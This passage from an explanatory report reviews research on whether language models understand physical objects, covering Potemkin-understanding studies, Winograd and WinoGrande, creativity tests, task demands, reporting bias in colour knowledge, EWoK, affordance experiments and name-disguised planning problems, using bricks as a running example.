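A model could fail like this because it consistently applies a slightly wrong idea of a concept, or because it has no stable idea of the concept at all. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the result was an example of the concept. The scores were again doubled, and halving them gives a self-contradiction rate of about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, also contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3,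 the model it was built on, but it was worse at editing, so a more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate.

Llama-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are text-only, failed about as often as the other models. Qwen2-VL, which reads images, failed most often on classification and generation. The comparison is crude because the models differ in many other ways, but it gives no reason to think that learning from text caused the failures.

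*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the assumption about people is wrong too, because students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams, and many could recite what a haiku is without being able to write one. The post also objects that doubling the classification errors makes them look worse. But its table halves the failure rates for classification, generation and editing, when according to the paper's caption only the classification figures had been doubled. The generation and editing rates really were 40%.

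The post's most damaging complaint is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the concern about difficulty with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but a few examples are not enough to calculate a failure rate. The problem is worst in the questions about psychological biases. For the classification task, three psychologists voted on whether each of 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting showed a given bias, so a model that agreed with an outvoted psychologist was marked wrong.

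The strict definition is also a problem because, if f has to match f* everywhere, a single slip shows a lack of understanding, and experienced bricklayers would fail along with the models. A 40% failure rate is too high to dismiss as slips without a human figure to compare it with. But the models also succeeded 60% of the time at tasks that are often harder than reciting a definition, so it would be wrong to conclude that they know nothing about the things they can define. The study does show that a correct definition is much weaker evidence of other abilities in models than the researchers expected it to be in people.

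*PotARCin* (2026), a newer study, avoids the problem of memorised definitions by using puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the models had to work it out, and they had to write it as a program. The researchers could run the program and compare its output with the model's other answers about the same puzzle. Sometimes a program counted as correct while another of the model's answers was wrong. In 21.1% of those cases on the original ARC puzzles, the program agreed with the wrong answer, which suggests a shared mistake. In the rest, the model's answer contradicted a rule it had written down correctly.

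*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found a different weakness, in how models judge definitions. The models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they couldn't reliably tell whether a definition was true if it used the right sort of vocabulary, and they rejected some correct ones. A similar check for bricks would compare two definitions that both use building vocabulary: the true "A brick is a block of fired clay that builders lay in mortar because it resists crushing" and a false version ending "because it bends under load".

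None of the 32 concepts in the Potemkin study was a physical object or property, but its design would be easy to adapt to one. Take "brittle", meaning that something breaks without bending much first. After asking for a definition, an examiner would ask the model to classify a house brick, a rubber doorstop and a sheet of peanut brittle fresh from the pan. The peanut brittle is the most interesting item because "peanut" and "brittle" appear together in many recipes, yet the hot sheet bends. To test generation, the examiner could ask for an object that is heavier than a brick, fits in a shoebox and is not brittle. To test editing, the examiner could describe a brick that breaks when it lands on concrete and ask for one change to the scene that would save it. Replacing the concrete with a mattress would be a good answer, but painting the brick red would not.

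Such a test would have a big advantage over the original, since nobody would need to vote on whether the hot sheet bends. The examiner should also give the questions to fifty people. If the model failed far more often than the people who could define "brittle", its definition would be poor evidence that it knew how brittle things behave.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Tests of this kind have misled researchers before. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. The task is to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" becomes the suitcase. The two versions are a minimal pair, which means they differ in one detail, and a person needs only a rough idea of trophies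 and suitcases to get both right. The designers tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't solve by looking up which words tend to appear together.

For a few years this looked like a good choice. In the first round of a public contest in 2016, the best program got 58% of the pronoun questions right. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, at Google, tried a much simpler method than building a program to reason about the objects in the questions. They replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and had language models calculate which sentence was more probable. For example, the models compared "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" with "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too big." Their best combination of models got 63.7% of a standard set of 273 questions right.

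Some of the questions were easier than intended. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that in 37 of the 273, one noun fit the rest of the sentence better than the other. A question built on "The brick smashed the vase because it was so fragile" would have this flaw, because "vase" and "fragile" are associated regardless of which object smashed the other. Trinh and Le's combined models got about 84% of those 37 questions right, but only about 61% of the others. The easy questions raised the models' overall score, but there were too few of them to explain the later results.

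In 2020 GPT-3 scored close to 90%. OpenAI's researchers checked for contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, and found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training data, in a different format. GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the questions that the check had not flagged, which suggests that memorising the answers explains a small part of the score. The training data may also have included discussions of similar sentences, which a search for matching text would miss.

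Two of the challenge's three proposers, Davis and Morgenstern, later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan and others. They accepted that language models had beaten the test but denied that this showed human-like common sense. The flaws they pointed to in the test were real, and others had documented them before GPT-3 existed, which counts against the criticism that they changed the standard once models had met it.

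Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande in 2019 to try to fix these flaws with a larger, filtered set of problems. Paid workers wrote about 44,000 problems in the same style. The researchers then used a neural network to turn each problem into a list of numbers, and trained many simple predictors on random samples of these lists. Each predictor only multiplied the numbers by weights and added them up. The researchers removed problems that the predictors got right too often, since the wording probably revealed the answer. People scored 94% on the remaining problems, while the best model at the time scored 79% after training on the full set of practice problems. GPT-3 scored about 70% without practice problems or examples, and in 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4.

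The filter removes patterns that those simple predictors can detect, but a large model may detect others. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) measured how common each word in ordinary English sentences is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its static embedding is to those of the words around it. Together, these measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that language models gave to the words. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to such similarity may partly explain why models do well on tests of everyday knowledge, including WinoGrande.

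It is easy to read too much into this striking figure. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most words in ordinary sentences are easy to predict from their neighbours anyway. A trophy question is a rare case where two sentences share nearly all their words but need opposite answers. A model could follow simple patterns 98% of the time and either do something cleverer in exactly those rare cases or fail in all of them, and the overall figure would hardly change.

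Changing the scoring helps more here. A model that always picks the trophy gets one answer right in every pair, so it scores 50%. If the examiner gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right, the same model scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this stricter rule in 2021, and tested models without training them on practice problems, popular models of the time did no better than chance. They concluded that most of the apparent progress had come from the practice problems.

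Even a perfect score under the stricter rule would not show that a model knows anything about trophies in particular. Someone who knows that "A doesn't fit in B" means that A is too big or B is too small can answer the question about any two nouns, even if "trophy" is replaced with "brick" or a made-up word like "blicket". This is real knowledge about objects, but only about their relative size.

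### Uses for a brick

In the other test, the American psychologist J. P. Guilford asked people to list as many uses as they could for a common object. A brick, this report's example, became one of the standard objects. Psychologists count the uses and the categories they fall into, and rate how original the uses are. Grinding the brick into pigment rates as more original than building a wall with it.

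The test relies on people inventing at least some of their answers on the spot, which even people do only part of the time. In a 2007 study, Ken Gilhooly and colleagues had participants think aloud during the task and found that their first answers mostly came from memory. Later answers came from strategies such as thinking about the object's properties and what they are good for, or imagining taking the object apart. These later answers are more useful for testing knowledge of bricks, because someone who starts from "heavy, flat and doesn't burn" and arrives at "hold down a tarpaulin next to a campfire" has used facts about the object.

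Textbooks, creativity workshops and websites have published lists of uses for a brick for decades, so a language model can suggest doorstops, bookends and pigment from memory. It may never need to go beyond such remembered answers. A psychologist can learn something about how a person thinks from a long list of uses, but a model's long list may only show what has been written down.

In 2022, Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the task, with a book, a fork and a tin can as the objects, and compared its answers with ones they had already collected from people. Experts rated the answers for originality, usefulness and surprise. People did better overall, though the researchers expected that to change before long. Two years later, Kent Hubert, Kim Awa and Darya Zabelina tested GPT-4 against 151 people, using a fork and a rope, and GPT-4's answers scored higher for originality.

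Automatic scoring makes such results hard to interpret. Hubert and colleagues measured originality by semantic distance, or how far apart the object and the proposed use are in a static word embedding. "Use the rope to tie up a boat" scores low because "rope", "tie" and "boat" often occur in similar contexts. "Use the rope as a parliament" would score well, even though a rope can't serve as one. Unusual combinations of words score well, so a program that knew nothing about ropes could do well by avoiding familiar phrases. Raters who judge usefulness, as in Stevenson's study, would reject that use of a rope.

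Checking these models for copying is also difficult. OpenAI has not published the training text of GPT-3 or GPT-4, so outside researchers can't search it for the models' answers. Asking about a fork instead of a brick does not help much, because creativity tests often use forks too. Copying is much easier to check in models with public training data. Michaelov and colleagues, for example, searched their models' training data and kept only test sentences that did not appear in it. A researcher could likewise search for each use that such a model proposes for a brick. An exact search will miss paraphrases, so a use that does not turn up may still have come from a differently worded list. Finding the same use many times is more informative, because the model should then get no credit for inventing it.

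### Wrong answers from a model that knows better

All these problems make models look better than they are. In 2021 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that tests can just as easily make them look worse. An experimenter can test whether a mouse can learn a maze by putting food at the end, because the mouse wants the food and will go to it if it can find the way. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no such reason to give right answers. Many of the writers it learned to predict were ignorant or joking, and predicting a writer well includes working out which mistakes that writer would make and reproducing them.

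If a text begins like a homework post by someone who thinks bricks float, a good prediction of the next line may well be a claim that bricks float. A tester who takes this claim as the model's opinion has confused the model with the person whose post it is continuing.

Armstrong's trick prompt for GPT-3 shows how easily this happens. It was a numbered list of rules for whoever continued the text, including rules to identify themselves, avoid lists, write out numbers in words and end every sentence with three periods. The ninth rule told them to ignore the tenth and eleventh, and the eleventh broke off mid-sentence. GPT-3 finished that sentence with a remark about the children's novel *Island of the Blue Dolphins*, then gave a list of facts about the book, breaking most of the rules.

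Armstrong took this as a sign that GPT-3 had not understood the text, and thought most people would have understood it easily. Several commenters disagreed. One remembered a classroom exercise in which a sheet tells pupils to read everything before starting, and the last line tells them to write their name and do nothing else. He said most people fail it, and suggested trying such questions on more humans before making claims about them. Another pointed out that a program that predicts the next piece of text would obviously expect rule 12 after rule 11.

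A few commenters wrote replies that obeyed most of the rules, so the task was possible. But a model that had understood every word could still have continued the list, because nothing outside the text indicated that the rules applied to its own output. The result is almost no evidence about understanding. Instruction training removes much of this ambiguity for current chatbots, though it doesn't settle which of two reasonable readings a careless examiner intended.

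Nostalgebraist also saw a problem with using prompts to compare models. A prompt tests both whether a model can work out what the task is and whether it can do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model works out the task 50% of the time and a larger one 90% of the time, and that both answer 80% of the questions correctly once they know what to do. If a model that misreads the task always fails, the small model scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% and the large one 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The whole gap comes from the larger model being better at working out the task, but someone comparing the scores could wrongly conclude that it has learned far more about bricks.

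He found support for this in experiments that another blogger, janus, ran on French-to-English translation. When GPT-3 failed without examples in the prompt, it often produced a line break or more French instead of attempting a translation. Examples helped mainly by indicating that the task was translation, since a few dozen sentences are too few to teach a model French.

The same thing can happen with facts. OpenAI published a chart that it interpreted as showing that small models think every American president is George Washington. Nostalgebraist instead gave versions of GPT-2 a list of presidents with their dates in office and checked what each model predicted as the next name. The smaller models often ranked the right president among their ten most likely guesses, even when he wasn't their first. The question-and-answer format had hidden this partial knowledge. But lists of presidents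 are among the most copied texts on the internet, so the list test also made it easier for a model that had only memorised the list to do well.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied this problem more systematically in a 2024 paper on task demands. They took the term from developmental psychology, where it means everything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A toddler who knows which cup holds the toy may still fail because the instructions were too long. Hu and Frank gave language models harder and easier versions of the same tests. For instance, they asked a model to produce an answer in one version and compared the probabilities it gave to ready-made answers in another. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions of tests covering analogies, reasoning puzzles, word prediction and judgements of grammar. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters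 and less training data. A researcher who used only the demanding version would therefore exaggerate how much small models lack, as nostalgebraist had warned.

The effect persists in larger models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. The models' lists matched the human ones poorly, and larger models did no better. On a rating task, however, the models showed a reasonable grasp of the same kinds of concept. From the lists alone, they would seem to have learned much less.

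Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model answers correctly. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) reviewed more than 250 studies of models from before the chatbot era or its first few months, and found that the models' basic abilities depended heavily on phrasing. Nostalgebraist compares this to a student who can do all the algebra on an exam but gets some questions wrong because they say "solve for X" rather than "find X". When people get half of a maths exam wrong, we assume that they never learned half of the material or got tired. We don't expect them to know how to solve an equation at the top of the page but not at the bottom. Keystone questions don't work for such a student, because neither a right answer nor a wrong one reliably predicts the next.

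### What examiners should do about it

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Researchers establish this gradually for human tests, by checking that scores agree with other measures of the same ability and predict what people do outside the test. All of that evidence comes from people, so it does not show that the test measures the same ability in a language model.

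Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, made this point in a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how to evaluate the cognitive abilities of language models. She advises researchers to use new questions, include control conditions that rule out simpler explanations, and not assume that a model succeeds in the way a person would. Few tests follow such advice fully. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16% used statistical tests or reported how uncertain their results were.

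The least demanding questions about bricks, such as choosing between "stays" and "falls", are also the easiest to answer correctly through a loose association between words. Asking for a full explanation makes this less likely, but a model might then fail because it explains badly or misreads what the examiner wants.

Control questions are the best way to distinguish trouble with the test format from ignorance about bricks. Before asking about the overhanging brick, an examiner can ask about an empty cup standing on a table, using the same wording and format. A model that gets this wrong is probably having trouble with the format, and its answer about the brick should count for little. If it gets the control right and then answers that the overhanging brick stays put, the format is a much less likely explanation. The examiner should also include cases that no one would normally put in an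 exam, such as the foam block sitting in the middle of the tin, because the usual human tests would never catch a mistake there.

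## Questions about properties and uses that texts rarely state

Writers tend to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual, so how often something appears in text differs from how often it happens. Hardly anyone writes that a brick kept its shape when they picked it up, because readers take that for granted, but a local paper will report a brick going through a shop window. In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme measured this tendency by counting short sequences of words, and called it reporting bias. Without it, it would be very hard to tell knowledge of bricks from knowledge of the word "brick".

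An examiner can easily use misleading phrases to write questions where word associations lead to the wrong answer. Wrong answers to such questions are hard to interpret, though, because a model may be able to learn facts from text but never have come across the one it needed.

### Green bananas

Most people agree that bananas are typically yellow, but "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a test around such mismatches in *The World of an Octopus* (2021).

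The researchers first needed to know what colours things really are. Counting colours in photographs proved impractical, partly because lighting varies so much, so they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven basic colours. Every batch included spinach, and the researchers accepted a batch only if the ratings made spinach more than half green. They converted each worker's ratings for an object into shares that add up to 100%, then averaged across workers, which made lemons, for example, 73% yellow.

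The objects fell into three groups: 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with two to four, such as apples, and 115 that can be almost any colour, such as shirts. Writers mostly mention an object's colour when readers couldn't guess it. In the digitised books, they put a colour word before any-colour objects about 20% of the time and before single-colour objects about 6% of the time.

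Paik and colleagues then had GPT-2 and two other text-only models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, complete sentences such as "Most apples are…", and scored each model on the wording that worked best for each object. For single-colour objects, RoBERTa's top choice was right 42.9% of the time, while picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in the books was right 43.9% of the time. The models' colour rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the book counts and 0.40 with people's ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, did better than the text-only models in a separate comparison.

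Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand. Results from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Their more specific prediction, that reporting bias would affect single-colour objects most, also got only weak support. The models' correlation with people was 0.40 for those objects and 0.43 for any-colour ones, a tiny difference compared with the variation between objects.

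A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger text-only models on the same objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 picked the right colour for 82.3% of single-colour objects, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, for 80.8%. Without examples, PaLM's score fell to 53.0%. As with GPT-3's translations from French, the examples probably helped mostly by making the task clear. Across all the objects, PaLM's correlation with people rose from 0.53 in its smallest version to 0.66 in its largest, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

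So counts of neighbouring words cannot explain what the largest models got right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer word patterns still might. For example, "Leave them in a bowl until the skins turn yellow" gives the colour of a ripe banana without putting "yellow" next to "banana". The prompt was also about "most" bananas, and writers who use "most" may be more likely to mention the usual colour.

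Research from 2025 makes the first of these possibilities harder to dismiss. Michaelov and colleagues tracked language models' predictions during training and found that they first resembled the frequencies of single words, then counts of two-word sequences, and then counts of longer sequences, up to five words, the longest measured. The predictions of larger models moved furthest from the counts of short sequences. A falling resemblance to two-word counts would therefore be expected both from a model that had learned longer word patterns and from one that had learned about bananas.

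It seems odd, however, to count the sentence about the bowl of bananas against a model. A person blind from birth can learn the colour of bananas from the same sentence, and we would normally say that they had learned a fact. Typical colours are a good test of whether a model overcomes misleading frequencies in text, but they reveal little about whether it can work out facts it was never told.

### Which side the piano is on

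A model could pick "The fox chased the rabbit" as more plausible than "The rabbit chased the fox" because it is the more common sentence, without using any knowledge of what foxes do. To address this, *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) makes the right answer depend on the sentences just before it, so that the same sentence is plausible in one context and implausible in another.

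In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context (C₁) and right in the second (C₂). The two target sentences put the piano on Ali's right (T₁) or on Ali's left (T₂). Both the contexts and the targets are minimal pairs. The researchers calculated the probability that the model gives to each target after each context, and counted the whole item as right if

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

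Linguists already used a simpler version of this method to study grammar, checking whether a model gives a higher probability to "the boy eats" than to "the boy eat" (as Chang and Bergen describe). Each comparison in EWoK keeps the target the same and changes only the context, so how common each target sentence is doesn't matter. An item with one correct comparison earns half a point, and a model that ignores the context scores 0.5 overall.

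The full set has 4,374 items in eleven domains, five of them mainly about people or quantities. For the human scores, 1,262 people rated how much sense a context and target made together, from 1 to 5. Each person saw at most one of the four combinations in an item, so they could not compare them directly. People scored 0.951 overall, and the best of the twenty models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.801. The scores for the six domains about objects and space follow, and the best model differs from row to row.

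| Domain | Example | People | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material dynamics | folding fabric or pouring liquid | 0.911 | 0.816 | 0.885 |
| Physical dynamics | rolling or sliding | 0.833 | 0.706 | 0.920 |
| Physical interactions | moving towards the ground or away from it | 0.910 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| Material properties | transparent or opaque | 0.921 | 0.669 | 0.755 |
| Physical relations | which of two objects is bigger | 0.886 | 0.627 | 0.723 |
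| Spatial relations | left or right | 0.958 | 0.615 | 0.749 |

The models did best on materials, where word associations such as "fabric" with "fold" and "liquid" with "pour" can help a lot. They did worst on spatial relations, where "left" in the context may call for "right" in the target, although people did best on these items. The word-pattern account would predict this order for the models, but the spatial items may also just require more steps, so the order alone doesn't show that the account is right.

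Ivanova and colleagues checked for associations more directly by adding up the static word embeddings in each sentence and choosing the most similar match. This baseline scored 0.39, below what a model that ignores the context would get, probably in part because two contexts with the same words in a different order get identical sums. The language models were clearly doing more than adding up word embeddings, but unlike people, they tended to do better on the domains and versions where the baseline did better.

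The choice of names and objects also affected the models' scores more than it should have. The researchers made five versions of the test, changing details such as who turned and what was in front of them. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored between 0.696 and 0.771 depending on the version, while people's scores varied by less than 0.02. A related model, phi-1.5, scored higher than people on rolling and sliding, though that domain had only 75 items.

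People also made some strange mistakes. Many thought it made sense that a bakery north of Chao would be south of him after he turned around. Other apparent mistakes came from flawed test items. One item assumed that you can't see a cooler inside a car, but it could be visible through the windows.

All twenty models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had more than 70 billion parameters, so their scores don't show how well a strong model would do in 2026. When the researchers asked the models for ratings, as they had asked people, many gave the same number every time. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 0.775 to 0.588 when ties earned no credit. Task demands can make models score lower on ratings than on probabilities.

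Even a perfect score on EWoK would be only indirect evidence that a model knows about bricks, because the test mostly supplies the relevant facts in the context and the answer seldom depends on which object is involved. For example, the item in which Ali turns left in front of an object would work just as well if the object were a brick.

### Drying your feet with a shirt

Improvised uses depend much more on the particular object. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for an action that an environment makes possible for an animal. In the study of language, it now means a use that an object's physical properties make possible, such as propping a door open with a brick. Many affordances never appear in texts because nobody has had a reason to mention them.

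In 2000 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson used unusual uses of objects to test a theory of meaning. If people understand words only through the other words they appear with, they should have trouble telling a possible improvised use from an impossible one when the words are equally unrelated in both. The psychologists wrote 18 short scenarios. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and needs to dry his feet, and he uses his towel, his shirt or his glasses. The towel is the usual choice, the shirt is less familiar but would work, and the glasses would be useless.

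Glenberg and Robertson compared people with Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), an early kind of static word embedding based on which passages each word appears in. They chose the objects so that, on average, those with possible uses and those with impossible uses were equally unrelated to the rest of the scenario by LSA's measure. People still rated the possible uses as much more sensible.

LSA could not have passed this test, because Glenberg and Robertson used its own measurements to choose the items. People did pass, so they must have used something besides the relatedness that LSA measures. Glenberg and Robertson thought it was bodily experience. Brendan Johns and Michael Jones later reproduced the human order (towel, then shirt, then glasses) by combining word co-occurrence with information about how things look and feel. That information came from descriptions that other people had supplied,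 which suggests that the missing knowledge can be put into words but that ordinary texts leave it out.

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*. They measured the surprisal of the words, which is −log₂ p for a word with probability p, so a probability of 1 in 8 gives a surprisal of 3 and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10. If a model takes account of affordances, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt" in Erik's story.

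On average across the scenarios, GPT-3 distinguished possible from impossible uses, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference. An earlier study had found BERT competitive with people at predicting what objects are used for, so BERT seems to have learned familiar uses but not how to judge unfamiliar ones. The word-pattern account explains this easily. GPT-3's result is harder for that account to explain, because a model driven by simple association should also have preferred the towel to the shirt, and GPT-3 did not do so reliably. With only 18 scenarios, though, the experiment could easily have missed such a preference.

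The researchers then asked how well GPT-3 could account for people's judgements. They kept ratings from 123 students, who each saw one version of every scenario and rated it from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in the ratings, while a label that marked each use as possible or impossible explained 34%. Adding the label to surprisal improved the predictions a great deal, so GPT-3 had captured only part of what people based their ratings on.

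This probably underestimates what GPT-3 had learned. The students judged whether a sentence made sense, while surprisal measures how likely someone is to write it. A model that knew a shirt can dry feet would still expect most people with wet feet to reach for a towel. Jones and colleagues left open whether more data and larger models would close the gap or models would need something like a body.

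GPT-4 came out the next year. In an April 2023 article for The Conversation, Glenberg and Cameron Jones, the lead researcher on the replication, described three of the scenarios that GPT-3 got wrong. It had ranked a stone above a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun above a sandwich wrapper for covering hair at work. GPT-4 got all three right. Glenberg and Jones could not repeat the full analysis because GPT-4 did not provide word probabilities. They also pointed out that GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its success doesn't show that text is enough. The scenarios had also been in print for over twenty years, so contamination could have helped.

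They did find a new question that GPT-4 got wrong. Asked which would hold water better, it chose a cup with the bottom cut off over a light bulb with the bottom cut off. The cup would be an open tube, while the bulb would be a glass bowl if its bottom is the metal end that screws into the socket. But a bulb hanging from a ceiling has its round end at the bottom, and without that end it would hold water no better than the cup. GPT-4 probably shouldn't have chosen the cup under either reading, but one ambiguous question is weak evidence that it doesn't understand containers.

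In the same article, Glenberg and Jones write that GPT-3 can only fake affordances, by having come across something similar online. If that explanation is applied to every right answer, it becomes a version of the word-pattern account that no test could refute. A fairer test would ask people and the model the same question about new scenarios, like Glenberg and Robertson's, written after the model's training ends.

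### A mop made from plastic bags

Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, used more detailed stories about household objects, in which the relevant facts could change one at a time. They borrowed the experiment from Sergio Chaigneau and colleagues, who had run it on people in 2004. In the basic mop story, Jane wants to wipe up some water and ties thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later John finds the object, also wants to wipe up some water, and presses the cloth against the spill. They used similar stories about a pencil and a whistle.

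Each altered version changes why someone made the object, what it is made of, what the user wants, or what the user does with it. In one version, the stick has plastic bags on the end instead of cloth. After each story, people rated how likely it was that John wiped up the water, whether the story illustrated the function of a mop, and whether "mop" was an appropriate name for the object.

On the first two questions, the object's structure and the user's action mattered far more than the reason for making it or the user's goal. This makes sense, because thick cloth absorbs water regardless of why Jane tied it to a stick. Structure mattered most for the name.

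GPT-4 followed this pattern closely, including the exception for names. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.92 with people's on the same seven-point scale and 0.88 with yes-or-no answers. GPT-3 reached 0.81 with yes-or-no answers but did not follow the pattern. The theory behind the experiment predicts that structure should matter more than history, and action more than goal, on each of the three questions. GPT-3 got four of these six comparisons right with yes-or-no answers and three on the seven-point scale, while guessing would get three right on average. Musker and Pavlick also tried five other ways of presenting the stories to GPT-3, but these only lowered its correlation with people.

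Word association could explain some of GPT-4's success, since "cloth" goes better with "wipe" than "plastic bags" does. It is less clear why a model that relied on association would be so little affected by Jane's reasons, which also involve wiping up a spill. The result therefore fits object knowledge better than a general bias toward mop-related words. However, the test covers only three objects, and GPT-4 was also trained on images, so the result can't settle the question for models trained only on text. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude from such a test that a model processes concepts as people do.

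### Looking at a room from the other side

More recently, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 computer-generated furnished houses, described to them only in text. The descriptions were in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German. The simplest questions require only a fact about a single object. Harder ones require the model to work out directions from a different viewpoint, update the scene after someone moves things, or list the objects and their locations in a structured format.

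The thirteen models did very badly on questions about viewpoints, but somewhat better on harder questions. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, apparently still text-only at the time, scored about 89% on single facts, about a quarter on viewpoints, and more than half on scenes that change. Excluding cases where a model failed even the simple questions, every model in every language scored less than half as well on viewpoints as on single facts.

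Pan and colleagues also gave the test to a small group of native speakers, who worked from the text alone. They scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages and about 41% on scenes that change. GPT-4o's score on the viewpoint questions in English was also low, at 32%, but higher than the speakers'. The models' scores alone therefore may not show that they can repeat descriptions of a room without having any idea of its layout.

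These people's failure doesn't show that they can't imagine a room from the other side. Pan and colleagues think holding so much description in mind overloads working memory. That may be true of people, but it may not explain a model's failure, because a model can consult the whole description at every step. Random guessing should get some questions about left and right correct, so the answer format or the scoring may have contributed to the zeros. In any case, a model's failure on questions that everyone fails is poor evidence that it learned only word patterns.

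The comparison between languages is more useful. On yes-or-no questions about turning around, Qwen2.5-7B, a small text-only model, scored 90% in English and between 0% and 3% in most other languages. The furniture was the same in every language, so the model's success in English depended on the wording. Asking models to reason step by step raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score by 32 points and lowered Qwen's by 16. Pan and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, which might do considerably better.

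### A brick and a sponge

A minimal pair about bricks can use EWoK's scoring and still depend on facts about the objects that the text doesn't mention, like the example with Erik's shirt. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Context | "The sponge is squashed." | "The sponge keeps its shape." |
|---|---|---|
| The brick lies on the sponge. | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| The sponge lies on the brick. | 0.005 | 0.003 |

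This model gets the item right, because each target is more probable in the context where it belongs (0.020 against 0.005, and 0.003 against 0.001). It still assigns "squashed" the higher probability in both rows. This could be due to reporting bias, since people seldom write about sponges that keep their shape. Comparing down the columns keeps that bias from affecting the score. The two contexts also contain the same words, so a sum of static word embeddings would be identical for both.

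A model could answer correctly without knowing anything about bricks if it had learned only that whatever lies underneath gets squashed. An examiner could check this by replacing the brick with an empty matchbox, which should barely squash the sponge. But "brick" is associated with "heavy" and "matchbox" isn't, so the model could get this second comparison right through word association. A model that passed both would need at least a combination of the two patterns, such as "a heavy thing on top of a soft thing squashes it". That is close to ordinary knowledge about objects, wherever the model got it.

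A model could pass both comparisons with only a vague idea of a brick's weight, and its answers might still be consistent with a brick as heavy as a piano. To find out, the examiner could ask what would happen if the brick were placed on a slice of bread, a bar of soap and an unopened tin of beans. An ordinary brick flattens only the bread, but one as heavy as a piano might well ruin the soap and perhaps the tin. Because each object withstands a different amount of force, answering correctly requires a rough idea of the brick's weight, which a general association with "heavy" does not supply.

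Some kitchen sponges dry as hard as wood, so someone who has one might reasonably answer that a sponge would hold the brick. The item should therefore say that the sponge is damp.

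## Tests that change the words or the rules

A question about a brick on a sponge still contains the word "brick", so a model can use the word's associations from print. Some researchers have tried to remove that help. They take a problem a model can solve, keep its structure, replace the familiar names with unrelated ones and measure how far the score falls. Others keep the familiar words but change a fact so that the usual answer becomes wrong. If a model relies only on familiar phrasing, it should fail after either change.

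This kind of test is older than language models. In 1998 Drew McDermott disguised some of the problems in a contest for planning programs by changing the names in them, to check that the entrants had no built-in tricks for particular subjects. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such programs work from formal rules, so the names make no difference to them. Changing the names turned out to have a large effect on language models.

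### Blocks that crave one another

In Blocksworld, a standard exercise in automated planning, a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange a few blocks on a table. If the hand is empty, it can pick up a block from the table or unstack one from another block, provided the block it takes has nothing on top. It can then put the block down on the table or stack it on another block with nothing on top.

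Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and D is alone on the table. The goal is to have C on A and A on D. The hand has to take the tower apart from the top, and the shortest plan takes six steps. The "Mystery" version disguises the same problem as follows.

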